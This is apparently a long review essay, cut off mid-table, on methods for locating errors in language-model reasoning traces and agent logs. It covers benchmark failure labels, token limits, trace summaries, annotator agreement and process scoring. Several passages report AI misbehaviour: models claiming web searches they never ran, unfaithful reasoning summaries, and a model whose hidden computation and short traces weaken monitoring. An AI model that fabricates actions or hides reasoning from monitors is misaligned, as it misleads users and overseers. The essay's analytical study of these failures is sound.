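*FlagEval Findings Report* (BAAI FlagEval Team, 2025) tested reasoning models on newly collected questions and also set out to describe how they reasoned. After reading some traces, the team concluded that the links between sentences or paragraphs would be very hard to interpret accurately. The report cites an experiment in which people couldn't infer whether one step of a trace had caused another. ReasoningFlow's annotators had a different task, which was to mark the earlier steps a sentence uses. The traces were also thousands of tokens long, too long for people to analyse many of them. They varied so much between attempts at the same question that a close reading of one might not apply to the next.

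The FlagEval team instead had GPT-4.1-mini answer questions about each trace as a whole, such as whether it was clearly redundant, whether the model was guessing, and whether the final answer differed from the reasoning's conclusion. The labels showed that answers sometimes differed from the conclusion and that models claimed to have run web searches without having web access. Finding such problems doesn't require working out how the steps connect, but a label for a whole trace can't identify the step that made an answer wrong. The team reviewed a sample of the labels and found very few "clear and obvious" errors, but this is a looser test than measuring how often two readers agree.

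Verbose traces can also lead researchers to study a different model's reasoning. In *What Do Claim Verification Datasets Actually Test?*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) studied what kinds of reasoning a model needs to judge whether a document supports a claim. They did not use DeepSeek-R1's traces because their verbosity would complicate the analysis. Instead, they collected 30,400 shorter traces from GPT-4o-mini, a non-reasoning model. They kept only the 24,100 whose verdict matched the dataset's label, and read 1,000 of those to sort the reasoning into six patterns.

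This is a sensible way to get readable text, but the filter removed the traces in which GPT-4o-mini had most likely gone wrong. To study errors, Rao and Callison-Burch trained a much smaller model on the remaining traces and categorised that model's mistakes. Neither part of the study shows how a reasoning model fails. The count for the most common pattern, matching the claim to a passage in the document, is also puzzling because its 27,988 instances outnumber the traces. Either some traces count more than once or the total includes traces that the filter removed.

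### Three ways to label a failure

Three benchmark papers from 2026 kept models' failed attempts and used a language model to label them. *PetriBench* (Koussios, Jäger and colleagues, 2026) tests models on Petri nets, diagrams in which tokens move between places according to fixed rules. One task is to count the different arrangements of tokens that are possible within a given number of moves. *Spatial Competence Benchmark* (Vira and Harris, 2026) sets geometry and planning tasks, such as reshaping terrain so that rainwater collects in the right places. *JFinBench* (Sugiura, Makino and Ishida, 2026) uses questions from six Japanese finance exams.

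| | Koussios and colleagues | Vira and Harris | Sugiura and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures labelled | 2,960, chosen by length | all attempts scoring below 0.6 | all answers scoring below 0.5 in one run per model |
| What the labeller read | prompt, response, Petri net; it could also run a solver | prompt, output, checker's report, trace if available | question, answer key, response |
| Who labelled | GPT-5.6 Sol, after a person had merged the categories | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.1, with cut-off answers detected automatically |
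| Label given | earliest failure, in one of five categories or none | exactly one of five categories | first error that derails the response, or a cut-off |
| Human check of labels | too many for people to check them all | none described | 30 failures |
| What the design can miss | how common each kind of failure is | a second cause in the same attempt | whether the model lacked a fact or misused it |

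### What the sample leaves out

For PetriBench, Koussios and colleagues grouped the failed responses by model, difficulty, task and type of answer, and took up to three from each group (the shortest, the median and the longest). An agent running GPT-5.6 Sol described the earliest concrete failure in each response without a list of categories. Another agent sorted the descriptions into detailed kinds of failure, and a person merged these into five. A new agent then relabelled every case.

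Choosing traces by length ensures that researchers read the longest ones, which they might otherwise skip when short of time. But most of the sample then comes from the extremes, and the limit of three hides how often each model failed. On the easy version of the counting task, GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest effort failed about 7 of 400 questions and Nemotron 3 Super failed about 395, yet each could contribute at most three of those failures to the sample.

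This affects one of the paper's main observations. As models used more reasoning effort, the number of sampled errors in applying the rules stayed fairly stable, while errors in searching, drawing conclusions and counting became less common. But GPT-5.6 Sol's failure rate on hard questions fell from 69% at medium effort to 22% at the highest, and the sample still took up to three failures from each group. Rule errors could therefore have become much rarer overall while making up a larger share of the remaining failures.

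The agent never chose the label "property inference", which covers invalid conclusions about the whole system, for the two tasks that don't require conclusions about the whole system. Koussios and colleagues present this as strong evidence that the labels are valid. But the agent could see which task it was labelling, so it could have ruled out the category without understanding the error.

### When every failure gets one label

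Vira and Harris's judge has to choose one of five labels for each failed attempt:

- **Evasion/Forfeit:** the model declines the task or returns an empty answer.
- **Trivialized/Misframed:** it solves a different or easier problem.
- **Runaway Overthinking:** it reasons at length without producing anything usable.
- **Local-Only:** its local logic is right, but the whole solution is inconsistent.
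- **Near-Miss:** the solution is mostly right and fails one check.

Giving each failure a single label makes models easy to compare, because each model's shares add up to 100%. But suppose a model overlooks a constraint, spends thousands of tokens on a plan that can't work, and then returns an empty answer. Three of the labels fit, and the judge may pick one that describes how the attempt ended instead of why it failed. The judge's confidence score can flag a doubtful choice but doesn't record the other labels that fit.

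The judge can also choose a label without relying much on the trace. In one task, the model has to join points into triangles so that no point lies inside the circle through any triangle's corners. Under this task's instructions, the judge should choose Local-Only if many triangles are missing or wrong, and Near-Miss if only a few are. A model that never tested the circles would also get many triangles wrong, so it would probably be labelled Local-Only, even though that label is supposed to mean that its local logic was right.

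When Claude Sonnet 4.5 had no tools, 68% of its labelled failures were Local-Only. The label may depend on the number of wrong triangles, so this figure is better evidence of what the wrong answers looked like than of how the model reasoned.

### Missing knowledge or bad reasoning?

JFinBench also assigns one label per failure, but the classifier has to pick the first error that derails the response. This should skip slips that the model corrects, so it gets closer to the cause of the failure than labeling the first error of any kind. The other categories cover wrong formats, answers cut off by the token limit, and correct answers that the grader wrongly rejected.

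For most models, the most common label was missing or mistaken knowledge, while calculation errors were rare. One of the researchers independently labelled 30 failures, five from each of the six categories, and agreed with 26 of the labels (an agreement of 0.84 when corrected for chance). All four disagreements were between missing knowledge and misreading or faulty reasoning, so the labels matched for only six of the ten failures from those two categories. Ten cases are too few for a reliable rate, but the paper's main finding depends on telling these two categories apart.

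A separate experiment is better evidence for the finding. When Sugiura and colleagues gave the models a terminal and web access, every model improved, by 0.6 to 29.9 percentage points. The four models whose tool use they analysed searched the web or visited pages in 56% to 66% of tasks and ran calculations in 9% to 28%. If faulty reasoning had caused most of the errors, looking up the law would probably have helped less.

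### Cut-off answers that look like bad reasoning

If the model in the pens example had reached its output limit after step 4, it would have had the right cost, £8, but no final answer, so outcome scoring would have marked the attempt wrong. A labeller told to find the error would probably have chosen the £6, which the model had already corrected.

*Scaling Reasoning Depth Reveals Three Tiers of Failure in Multi-Model Mathematical Deduction*, a small 2026 study, tested three reasoning models on 15 competition-level problems. It attributes eight of 11 errors to token limits that cut off a correct approach, and only two to logical mistakes that the models shared. The 95% confidence interval for the share of errors due to cut-offs is wide, at 48% to 91%. It's also unclear how the study counted errors. If each error were one of the 45 attempts, there would be at least four problems that all three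 models solved, but the abstract mentions only one.

A reader also can't be sure that an unfinished approach would have worked. A better test is to raise the limit and run the model again. Vira and Harris did this with their simplest group of tasks, and told the models what the limit was so that they could plan for it:

| Output limit (tokens) | GPT-5.2, average score | Claude Sonnet 4.5, average score |
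|---|---|---|
| about 1,000 | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| 32,768 | 0.76 | 0.55 |
| about 65,000 | 0.73 | 0.55 |

Most of GPT-5.2's failures at the lowest token limit disappeared at higher limits, so someone who analysed only the failures at the lowest limit might wrongly conclude that it couldn't do geometry. Raising the limit above 32,768 tokens no longer helped, so token limits are unlikely to explain many of the remaining failures.

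Whether an error analysis makes this mistake depends on how it handles unfinished answers. Sugiura and colleagues detected them automatically and found them mostly in five open models. Koussios and colleagues counted them separately from answers that their program couldn't read. Vira and Harris have no category for them. For the triangle task, they instruct the judge to label an answer with no readable list of triangles as Evasion/Forfeit, so the judge could record a model that ran out of tokens as one that gave up.

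Cut-offs also complicate JFinBench's evidence about knowledge. The four models that gained most from tools were all among the five prone to cut-offs. They may have gained partly because they could work over several turns and finish their answers, though they also had more room to improve than the leading models.

Still, a model that was cut off may have reasoned badly. *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (Al-Negheimish, Ilieva and Kim, 2026) tested whether models could tell if a statement followed from a set of facts and rules written in Prolog, a logic programming language. Two Qwen3.5 models ran out of tokens on problems that needed ten levels of deduction, although the typical problem was only about 2,500 tokens long and the models could write up to 82,000. Each step was simple and the rules had no dead ends, so the models shouldn't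 have needed nearly that much text. As with ARBOR's cut-off traces, the token limit explains why there is no answer, but someone still has to find out why the model kept writing.

### When only a summary is available

The best model in the Prolog study was GPT-5.5, but OpenAI provides only summaries of its reasoning. Al-Negheimish and colleagues examined these summaries for the longest problems, which needed 22 levels of deduction. They had made each unprovable statement by changing one fact in a provable version, so they knew which missing fact a model should identify if it really followed the rules.

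GPT-5.5 correctly answered "not provable" 84 times. These are the reasons its summaries gave, as classified by GPT-5.5 itself:

| Content of the summary | Cases |
|---|---|
| names the missing fact | 34 |
| names something else that could be proved | 21 |
| gives a vague or incomplete argument | 15 |
| gives only the answer | 14 |

Al-Negheimish and colleagues emphasise that about 60% of the summaries didn't name the missing fact, and conclude that the reasoning isn't faithful to the real derivation. That conclusion is reasonable for the 21 summaries that name the wrong obstacle. The other 29 contain too little detail to tell whether the model guessed or found the missing fact and left it out of the summary. Of the 55 summaries that name a specific obstacle, 34 (62%) name the right one.

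The evidence is much clearer for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, whose full traces are public. It correctly answered "not provable" 91 times, but only 11% of those traces named the missing fact. It also answered "not provable" for 97 of the 100 provable statements, so most of its correct answers probably came from giving that answer to almost everything. The researchers checked 10% of the automatic analysis by hand.

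Missing traces can also make comparisons between models unfair. Google didn't provide Gemini 3 Pro's traces, so Vira and Harris's judge had only the answer and the checker's report for that model. Some differences in the models' failure categories may therefore come from what the judge was given.

A model's visible derivation isn't a reliable substitute for its hidden reasoning trace. Koussios and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Sol with and without an instruction to reason step by step, and with hidden reasoning on or off. With hidden reasoning at medium effort, the model scored 54.3% with the instruction and 56.1% without it. With hidden reasoning off, it scored 25.7% and 24.2%, about the same as random guessing, even though some of its visible derivations were at least as long as its hidden traces. So when hidden reasoning is on, a mistake in the visible text may not be the one that led to the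 answer.

OpenAI has hidden its models' full traces since its first reasoning model. In *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026), the company's chief scientist explains that it hid o1-preview's traces to protect them from "supervision pressure". If users saw every trace, OpenAI would have reason to train models to write more acceptable ones, which might make the traces less revealing. A secondary reason was to stop other developers from training their models on the traces. As a result, outside researchers see only the summaries.

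### Reasoning that a model never writes down

Even a developer with access to the full trace can read only what the model writes. Just before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, The Information reported in *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* that a technique used to improve the model would also make it reveal less of its "thinking". *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step* (Kahn, 2026) identifies the technique as "recurrent depth".

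An ordinary language model runs its input through a stack of layers once for each token it writes. A model with recurrent depth repeats some of those layers several times for each token, which lets it do more computation without writing more words.

All language models do some unwritten computation, so what matters is how much more Astra can do. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* quotes Pachocki as saying that the depth of Astra's computation was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. The essay points out that running 32 layers twice gives the same depth as running 64 layers once. If Pachocki's figure is right, Astra can't do vastly more unwritten reasoning per token than older models, although the essay warns that developers may be able to increase the number of repeats later. According to Kahn, OpenAI said it had limited the technique to keep the written reasoning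 legible.

OpenAI's own tests do show that Astra's traces are less informative than those of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes how a second model answered questions about what Astra had done, such as whether a hint had changed its answer. When this monitor could see only the trace, it did worse on Astra than on Sol at most trace lengths. Most of the gap arose because Astra wrote shorter traces, some of them empty or nearly empty, that often left out the evidence the monitor needed. The gap mostly closed for longer traces. But in one set of health questions, the testers made a change that influenced Astra's answers, and the traces justified those answers with reasons that appeared unrelated to the change.

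These tests measured whether a monitor could answer a specific question about the model's behaviour, which is easier than finding the cause of a wrong answer. They also don't show that recurrent depth made the traces shorter. Pachocki gives three reasons why written reasoning is becoming less useful for monitoring, none of them a change in architecture. One is that better initial training has made models much more capable without written reasoning. So the reports were right that Astra reveals less, but the published evidence doesn't establish that the new technique is the cause.

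Artificial Analysis found that Astra used about a third as many output tokens as Claude Fable 5.1. Astra may write less padding, need fewer steps or leave more steps unwritten. Only less padding would clearly make an error easier to find. If a model answered the pens question with only "the change is £3", a reader would know that the answer was wrong but not whether the model had misread the price, multiplied wrongly or subtracted wrongly.

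## Locating errors in the records of AI agents

A model can leave much of its reasoning unwritten, but software normally logs what an AI agent does. An agent is a language model that works on a task by calling tools, such as a search engine or a command line, and reading the results. Its messages, tool calls and results are together called an agent trajectory. The log records actions and results as separate events, so a reader can distinguish what the agent decided to do from what the tools returned, and can check a claim such as "all tests pass" against the actual output.

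Finding the cause of a failure can still be harder in an agent's record than in a reasoning trace. The reader has to understand the tools, files and websites as well as the argument, and several agents may share the work. An agent also can't always undo a mistake it notices because, as *AgentProcessBench* points out, it may already have sent an email or deleted a file.

### One wrong price in 223 steps

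*LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a team of agents planning a three-day trip to Fort Lauderdale on a budget of $1,200. At step 72, a search returns accommodation prices. In steps 73 to 77, the accommodation agent records five places to stay and treats each nightly price as the total for two nights. The team chooses the place recorded in step 74, which costs $317 a night. A verifier approves the budget and later rechecks the accommodation, and a manager corrects an unrelated error in the food budget, but neither notices that two nights cost $634. With $596 for flights, the trip comes to $1,230 before food.

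The benchmark gives step 73 as the root cause because the agent first misread a price there, but other answers are defensible. Step 74 contains the price the team used. All five records came from a single output, so they might have been one step in another log format. The search result didn't show whether its prices were per night, so the agent's mistake may have been failing to check. The automatic checker had failed the plan on common-sense grounds without testing the budget, so the price may not be why the run counted as a failure.

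Studies also differ in which step they look for. Zhang and colleagues look for the earliest decisive error that is still unrepaired at the end. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) looks for the first mistake, judged by what the agent knew at the time. *Who Broke the System?* (Xia, Gao and colleagues, 2026) looks for the earliest step at which correcting one action would have turned the failure into a success. Step 73 doesn't fit that last definition, since correcting it alone would leave the wrong price in step 74.

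The third definition is closest to what error attribution needs, but it's hard to test. Xia and colleagues note that changing one step often changes the later prompts, tool results and coordination between agents, so replaying a run can give unstable answers. In their method, a language model estimates the effect of a correction without carrying it out.

### How well models find the first mistake

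Rahman and colleagues tested six models as judges, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on failed runs from three kinds of task. Agents analyse biological data in the science tasks, use a command line in the terminal tasks, and fix reported problems in real code in the software tasks.

| Task | Failed runs | Average steps | Median position of first mistake | Exact step found, worst to best judge | Within three steps, best judge |
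|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 38 | 11.7 | 2.5 | 36.8–63.2% | 84.2% |
| Terminal | 541 | 34.8 | 7 | 22.7–32.3% | 54.2% |
| Software | 306 | 27.8 | 14 | 7.2–26.8% | 48.7% |

The judges did much better on the short science runs, but there were only 38 of these, and the best judge was right on 24. Chance also explains some of the gap, since a random guess would be right about once in 12 tries on a 12-step run and once in 28 on a 28-step run.

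Judges found the first mistake less often in software runs than in terminal runs, even though software runs were shorter on average, so length alone doesn't explain the difference. The first mistake typically came later in software runs. Its position may matter more than total length, because a judge has to get through every correct step before the mistake without wrongly flagging one.

Comparing long and short runs of the same kind of task would be a better test. Rahman and colleagues report that they did this and found that judges' errors were largest on the longest runs. But the paper has a placeholder where it should cite the figure, and it gives no numbers. A larger average distance from the right step would also be weak evidence, since a judge can miss by more steps in a long run.

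### Noticing a failure without locating it

The same judges also had to say whether a run contained a mistake. Their best F1 scores were 88% on terminal tasks, 80% on science and 70% on software. Terminal runs are about as long as software runs but gave much higher scores, so Rahman and colleagues conclude that length doesn't make a failure harder to notice, though it does make it harder to locate.

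One likely reason is that a run with errors often contains several wrong steps. A judge can notice the failure from any of them, but the later errors make the first mistake harder to pick out. In the larger collection behind the benchmark, terminal runs with errors had about 7.5 wrong steps each, and software runs had about three. On terminal tasks, the step after a wrong one was also wrong 58% of the time, compared with 5% after a correct step.

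However, the F1 scores exaggerate how well the judges did. Three quarters of the terminal runs had failed, so a judge that flagged every run would score 86%, only about two points below the best model. It would score 68% on software and 54% on science. Against that baseline, the judges were clearly useful only on the short science runs. On software, GPT-5.5 caught 82% of the failures but also flagged more than half of the correct runs.

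Whether an agent noticed its first mistake made little difference to whether it solved the task. Software agents succeeded 76% of the time in both cases. On terminal tasks, agents succeeded 18% of the time if they noticed and 16% if they didn't. Software agents probably did better because failing tests can lead them to fix errors they never explicitly recognised. Rahman and colleagues treat these figures as preliminary.

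### Is it the number of steps or the amount of text?

DeltaBench's judges did worse on longer reasoning traces, but the evidence from agents is less consistent. LongRCA Bench contains 1,140 failed runs averaging 156 steps. Zhang and colleagues tested six ways of finding the root cause, all with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The simplest gives the model the whole record at once. Their own method summarises the record in segments, uses the summaries to choose suspicious steps, and retrieves the original text of those steps. It then checks whether the error was already present in earlier instructions between agents.

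| Steps in the record | Exact step found, whole record at once | Exact step found, Zhang and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|
| 10–63 | 21.4% | 34.8% |
| 64–129 | 6.2% | 18.5% |
| 130–172 | 2.8% | 21.2% |
| 173–220 | 0.9% | 18.6% |
| 221–728 | 1.9% | 23.6% |

Both methods did best on the shortest records. Beyond 63 steps, the second method did not decline steadily, and it did better on the longest group than on the three next-longest groups. The groups contain different mixtures of tasks, so even the first drop may not be due to length.

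Zhang and colleagues also compared records from the same source. On travel planning and a set of customer-service tasks, all six methods did worse on the records with the most text than on those with the least. The number of steps between the root cause and the end of the record had no consistent effect. On travel planning, their method's accuracy rose from 16% to 21% as that number grew. For these tasks at least, the amount of text seems to matter more than how far back the error is.

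### Why people disagree about the root cause

The scores above rely on human labels as the correct answers, but people often choose different steps for the same record. Twenty-two computer science students labelled the records for LongRCA Bench, and 294 records had more than one annotator. Pairs of annotators chose the same step 40.3% of the time, and 38.1% of pairs chose steps more than 20 apart. Only about one in six disagreements was a difference of five steps or fewer.

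Some of the disagreement was about which agent to blame. Pairs of people who blamed the same agent chose the same step 59.0% of the time, compared with 3.8% for pairs who blamed different agents. People who choose the same step will usually blame the same agent, so this doesn't show that disagreement about the agent came before disagreement about the step. But 59% is low for pairs who blamed the same agent.

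Limited time may also have contributed. Annotators typically spent 30 to 40 minutes on a record, but the average record has about 182,000 characters, which would take more than two hours to read at the speed used earlier for reasoning traces. People can skim much of a log, but most annotators probably didn't read everything closely. They also had summaries written by a language model. These were supposed to describe events without judging them, but they could still have influenced which passages annotators opened.

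Two experts resolved the disagreements to produce the final labels, and the researchers dropped 60 of the 1,200 records because they remained ambiguous or had inadequate labels. This makes the labels more reliable than a single annotator's, but there is no measure of how often another pair of experts would reach the same result.

Annotators agreed much more closely in *CodeTracer* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2026). They started from the failing test, found the step that produced the error, and traced back through the decisions that led to it until they found no earlier error. On a sample of records with two annotators, agreement on the critical step was 0.73 by Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance. With dozens of steps to choose from, two people rarely agree by chance, so they probably chose the same step about three quarters of the time.

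| | LongRCA Bench | CodeTracer |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | mostly travel planning, also web, service, software and terminal tasks | software and terminal tasks |
| Average steps | 156 | 20 to 44, depending on the agent software |
| Annotators | 22 students | the paper's authors |
| Material | task, record, checker's result, model-written summaries | task, reference solution, working environment, other runs of the same task |
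| Starting point | none fixed | the failing test |

Any of these differences could explain the gap, and neither study separates them. The failing test and the reference solution probably matter a lot, because they show the annotator what went wrong at the end and what should have happened instead, whereas a bad travel plan may break several requirements for unrelated reasons. The sample may also have raised CodeTracer's figure, because it came from a collection that included successful runs, and two annotators would easily agree that a successful run has no critical step.

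High agreement also doesn't prove that the chosen step caused the failure. Two people who use the same rule to trace back from the same test may reach the same wrong step. Rahman and colleagues also report agreement on the location of the first mistake (a kappa of 0.73), but this isn't independent support because their software and terminal runs come partly from CodeTracer's data.

Li and colleagues also built a tool that helps a model search such records. It arranges the steps in a tree that separates actions that only inspect files from actions that change something, so the model can look at the changes first and open the details when it needs them. GPT-5's F1 for finding the wrong steps rose from 18.8% with the plain record to 48.0% with the tool, and it used about half as many tokens.

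It isn't clear whether the tool helps more on longer records. The paper reports that it beats a simpler version by 1.2 points on short records, 3.8 on medium ones and 5.1 on long ones, but these can't be a breakdown of the overall gain of about 27 points that the paper reports elsewhere.

### Labelling steps is easier than finding the first error

*AgentProcessBench* contains 1,000 agent records, averaging 8.5 steps each. A judge labels each step correct, neutral or wrong, where neutral covers reasonable exploration that didn't help. The best of 20 models, Gemini 3 Flash with thinking turned on, labelled 81.6% of steps correctly but gave the right answer about the first error in only 65.8% of records. The paper suggests that a mistake's consequences are easier to recognise than its origin.

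The scoring rules also contribute to the gap. As in the labelling by Yang and colleagues, steps that build on an uncorrected mistake count as wrong. Suppose the first error in a ten-step record is at step 4, steps 5 to 10 build on it, and a judge flags only steps 5 to 10. The judge has labelled nine of the ten steps correctly but missed the first error. A judge could therefore do well on step labels while repeatedly mistaking a consequence of the first error for the error itself.

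### When a model reads the record first

Records from search agents are especially long because they contain the web pages the agent read. *SearchAuditor* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) collects records of 1,243 failed searches, which average 65,100 tokens each. About 49,100 of those tokens are tool results, and only 15,300 are the agent's reasoning. At the same speed as before, reading one record in full would take almost three and a half hours, and reading all of them would take four people about six months of full-time work.

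Liang and colleagues therefore had a language model read each record first and suggest possible error locations, with reasons. One of four annotators then confirmed, corrected or rejected the suggestions and chose the critical step. The annotator also marked a range of acceptable steps around it to allow for some ambiguity. With GPT-5.5, the researchers' own method found the exact step in 44.9% of cases and a step in the acceptable range in 58.7%.

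The suggestions save time but may steer the annotators. An annotator who sees a plausible error in the suggested passage may never read the earlier passage where the error began. Liang and colleagues say that a model that reads a record once tends to pick a step after the one where the error began. If the screening model had that tendency, it could have led the annotators to pick later steps too. Annotators placed 45.9% of critical errors in the last third of the record, but there is no way to tell from this whether the suggestions had any effect. Each case had only one annotator, so there was no second label to compare.

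AgentProcessBench partly tests this risk. Its annotators could see labels from three language models as well as official solutions, and pairs of annotators agreed on 89.1% of steps. A separate group relabelled 100 records without seeing the models' labels and agreed with the original labels on 84.06% of steps. The researchers take this as a sign that the models' labels mostly made the work easier. The five-point drop could also mean that those labels had pulled annotators towards the same answers, but the effect can't have been very large. The result may not apply to search records, because AgentProcessBench's annotators had to judge every step and so were less likely to miss an error that the models had overlooked.

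### When the cause isn't a wrong step

In about 43% of the failed runs that Rahman and colleagues collected, annotators found no single mistake that decided the outcome. Sometimes the test conditions cause the failure, and comparing many records can reveal this more easily than reading one closely.

Transluce's *Diagnosing a performance regression on Terminal-Bench with Docent* (2026) investigated why GPT-5.1 Codex scored 36.9% on a set of command-line tasks when the older GPT-5 Codex had scored 43.4%. In Transluce's own runs, the newer model was 11.4 points behind. The investigation had three stages:

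1. A language model compared failed runs with the other model's successful runs on the same tasks, over 100 pairs in all, and explained each failure.
2. It looked for patterns across those explanations.
3. The researchers tested the main pattern by counting how often it occurred in the full set of runs.

GPT-5.1 Codex timed out in 49% of runs, compared with 29% for GPT-5 Codex, often while training a model, installing large packages or cracking a password. The instructions did not include a time limit. On tasks where neither model timed out, GPT-5.1 Codex scored seven points higher.

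This is good evidence that the lower score didn't come mainly from weaker ability. It doesn't prove that GPT-5.1 Codex would have won with unlimited time, because the tasks without time-outs are probably the quicker ones. Rerunning the tasks with a longer limit would test that, as Vira and Harris did with token limits. An annotator asked to name the first mistake in one of these records might have blamed the decision to start a long training run, but that was a reasonable choice for an agent that didn't know it had a deadline.

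## Scoring answers against scoring steps

Most benchmark developers score only the final answer, which avoids the problems of reading traces. How much information they lose depends on how often models reach right answers through bad reasoning, and on whether anyone could have judged the steps well enough to detect it.

### The case for each method

A program can compare an answer with the known answer in a fraction of a second and gives the same result every time. A trace of 469 steps takes no more work to mark than one of 14. The score doesn't depend on how someone divided the text into steps, how they prompted a judge, or whether the developer publishes its models' traces. Outcome scoring also doesn't penalize mistakes that the model corrects, such as the £6 in the pens example, which the first-error rule would count against the trace.

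Answers can even show which ability a model needs to improve, if the questions are designed for it. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 544 questions that are easy for people. Each group of questions is designed to depend on a single ability, such as counting objects or following a formatting rule. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, which a developer can see without opening a trace. But the developer can't tell from the score why a model miscounted the coffee mugs in a picture.

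Process evaluation can supply that kind of explanation. If a model gets the pens question wrong on half of its attempts, taking the most common of several answers will probably help if the cause is random slips in arithmetic, but not if the model often misreads the price. In *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models*, a survey of problem-solving methods, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) make this distinction and argue that outcome-only metrics often fail to diagnose failures. Several identical wrong answers would suggest a systematic error, but someone would have to look at the steps to find the misread price.

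Process evaluation can also detect answers that are correct by luck. If a model misreads a question but still reaches the right number, outcome scoring marks the answer correct, even though the same fault may lead to a wrong answer on the next question.

For some tasks, the user wants the steps themselves. In *Proof or Bluff?* (2025), experts graded models' written solutions to that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad, which asks for proofs. The models averaged less than 5% of the marks, even though reasoning models were already doing well in contests that ask only for a number. The result illustrates how far apart answer scores and proof scores could be for one generation of models, but it doesn't describe current ones. According to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), reasoning models have since won gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad,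 and in May 2026 an OpenAI model solved a famous open problem in one attempt. Kelly and colleagues also cite formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem and a formalization of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis in Lean 4, a language in which a program can check every step of a proof.

### How often a right answer hides flawed reasoning

Published rates of mismatch between answers and reasoning range from almost none to more than half. At the low end, *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used Gemini 2.5 Pro to compare models' solutions to MATH-500 problems with reference solutions, and described the mismatch as "extremely low".

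The result was very different when models had to choose the better of two responses to a prompt and explain the choice. The reasoning counted as sound if the model's criticisms were similar enough to those a person had written. The criticisms were flawed in 26% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct choices, 34% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's and 44% of those made by a small model trained to judge responses.

Zheng, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Unmasking Reasoning Processes*, tested 14 models on 150 problems in mathematics and logic. Of the models' 996 correct answers, 66 had a process score of three or less out of ten. *ReTraceQA* (2025), a benchmark of commonsense questions, found that a small model gave a correct answer despite flawed reasoning in up to 24% of instances.

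| Source | Task | Right answer, flawed reasoning | Share of what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | competition mathematics (MATH-500) | "extremely low" | not specified |
| ProcessBench | grade-school mathematics (GSM8K) | 3.5% | correct answers |
| Zheng and colleagues | mathematics and logic | 6.6% | correct answers |
| *ReTraceQA* | commonsense questions | up to 24% | instances |
| Wang and colleagues | choosing between two responses | 26–44% | correct choices |
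| ProcessBench | Olympiad mathematics (Omni-MATH) | 51.8% | correct answers |

Wang and colleagues attribute their two results to the number of possible answers. A model choosing between two responses will be right about half the time even if it has no good reason for its choice, but a model that makes a calculation mistake is unlikely to reach the right number by chance.

A hypothetical example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose a model reasons soundly on 60% of questions and always gets those right. On the rest, its reasoning is flawed and it picks one of the possible answers at random. The table shows the share of its correct answers that have flawed reasoning, and the same share for a stronger model that reasons soundly on 90% of questions.

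| Possible answers | Sound on 60% of questions | Sound on 90% of questions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 5% |
| 4 | 14% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.07% | 0.01% |

The same model can therefore seem to make many reasoning mistakes on a yes-or-no test and almost none on a test that asks for a number. A stronger model also gets fewer lucky answers on either test because it makes fewer reasoning mistakes.

The rate of lucky answers also depends on the denominator. On 1,000 questions with two possible answers, the weaker model would reason soundly on 600 and guess right on another 200. Those 200 lucky answers are 20% of all its traces, 25% of its correct answers and 50% of its flawed traces. *ReTraceQA*'s figure isn't a share of correct answers, so it can't be compared directly with the figures from ProcessBench.

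Guessing doesn't explain the 51.8% on Omni-MATH, since Olympiad problems can't be solved by picking answers at random. A model can find the answer by spotting a pattern without proving it, as in the FrontierMath traces, and ProcessBench counts a missing justification as an error. A more lenient standard would give a much lower rate. Of the traces read for *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, 10% had a correct answer and some error, but under 1% had an error that undermined the argument.

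The result on MATH-500 may be low partly because the judge was lenient. Other studies have found that such judges are biased towards correct answers. The rates for choosing between responses could be too high, because a model may have a good reason that the human critic didn't mention, and because true but minor criticisms also counted as flawed. Wang and colleagues tested their similarity measure on 49 labelled critiques. The version that best suited their purpose, which compares only the main criticisms, classified 45 of them correctly. Four mistakes in 49 are too few to account for a rate of 26%, but the sample is small.

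### What a low process score means

The 66 low-scoring answers in Zheng and colleagues' benchmark need a closer look, because the paper calls them "lucky guesses". Each problem has a reference list of the conclusions that a solution needs, and Gemini 3 Pro used it to mark each step of a model's solution as valid or not. The score is then

score = 10 × (valid steps ÷ all steps) − length penalty − early-error penalty

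with a minimum of zero. The length penalty is up to three points for having more or fewer steps than the reference. The early-error penalty is up to five points, and is largest when the first error is in the first step.

If the last step of the pens trace were corrected to £2 and the reference had three steps (the number of packs, the cost and the change), the trace would earn six points, because steps 2 and 3 are wrong and the other three of its five steps are valid. It would lose the maximum three points for having five steps instead of three. That would leave three points before any deduction for the early error, so the trace would count as a lucky guess even though the model fixed its mistake and derived the answer properly.

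The cut-off can also miss bad reasoning. If a five-step solution matches the reference in length and only its last step is wrong, it scores above three, even if that step makes the argument invalid. The 6.6% is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on the share of correct answers with flawed reasoning. The models also had to write their steps in a fixed format, so the rate may not apply to ordinary traces with hundreds of steps.

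The paper's main comparison is less informative than it looks because it sets the best model's answer score, 5.8 out of ten, against the average combined score for all models, 4.36. The process score makes up 70% of the combined score. The best combined score was 5.14, and some of the remaining gap comes from penalties that answer scoring doesn't include.

### How a judge's mistakes distort the count

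Most estimates of flawed reasoning rely on a judge that makes mistakes, and when flaws are rare, false alarms can easily outnumber correct detections. Suppose a model gives 800 correct answers, and 6.6% of them, about 53, have flawed reasoning. A judge that catches 80% of the flawed traces and wrongly flags 10% of the sound ones would flag about 42 flawed traces and 75 sound ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
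|---|---|---|---|
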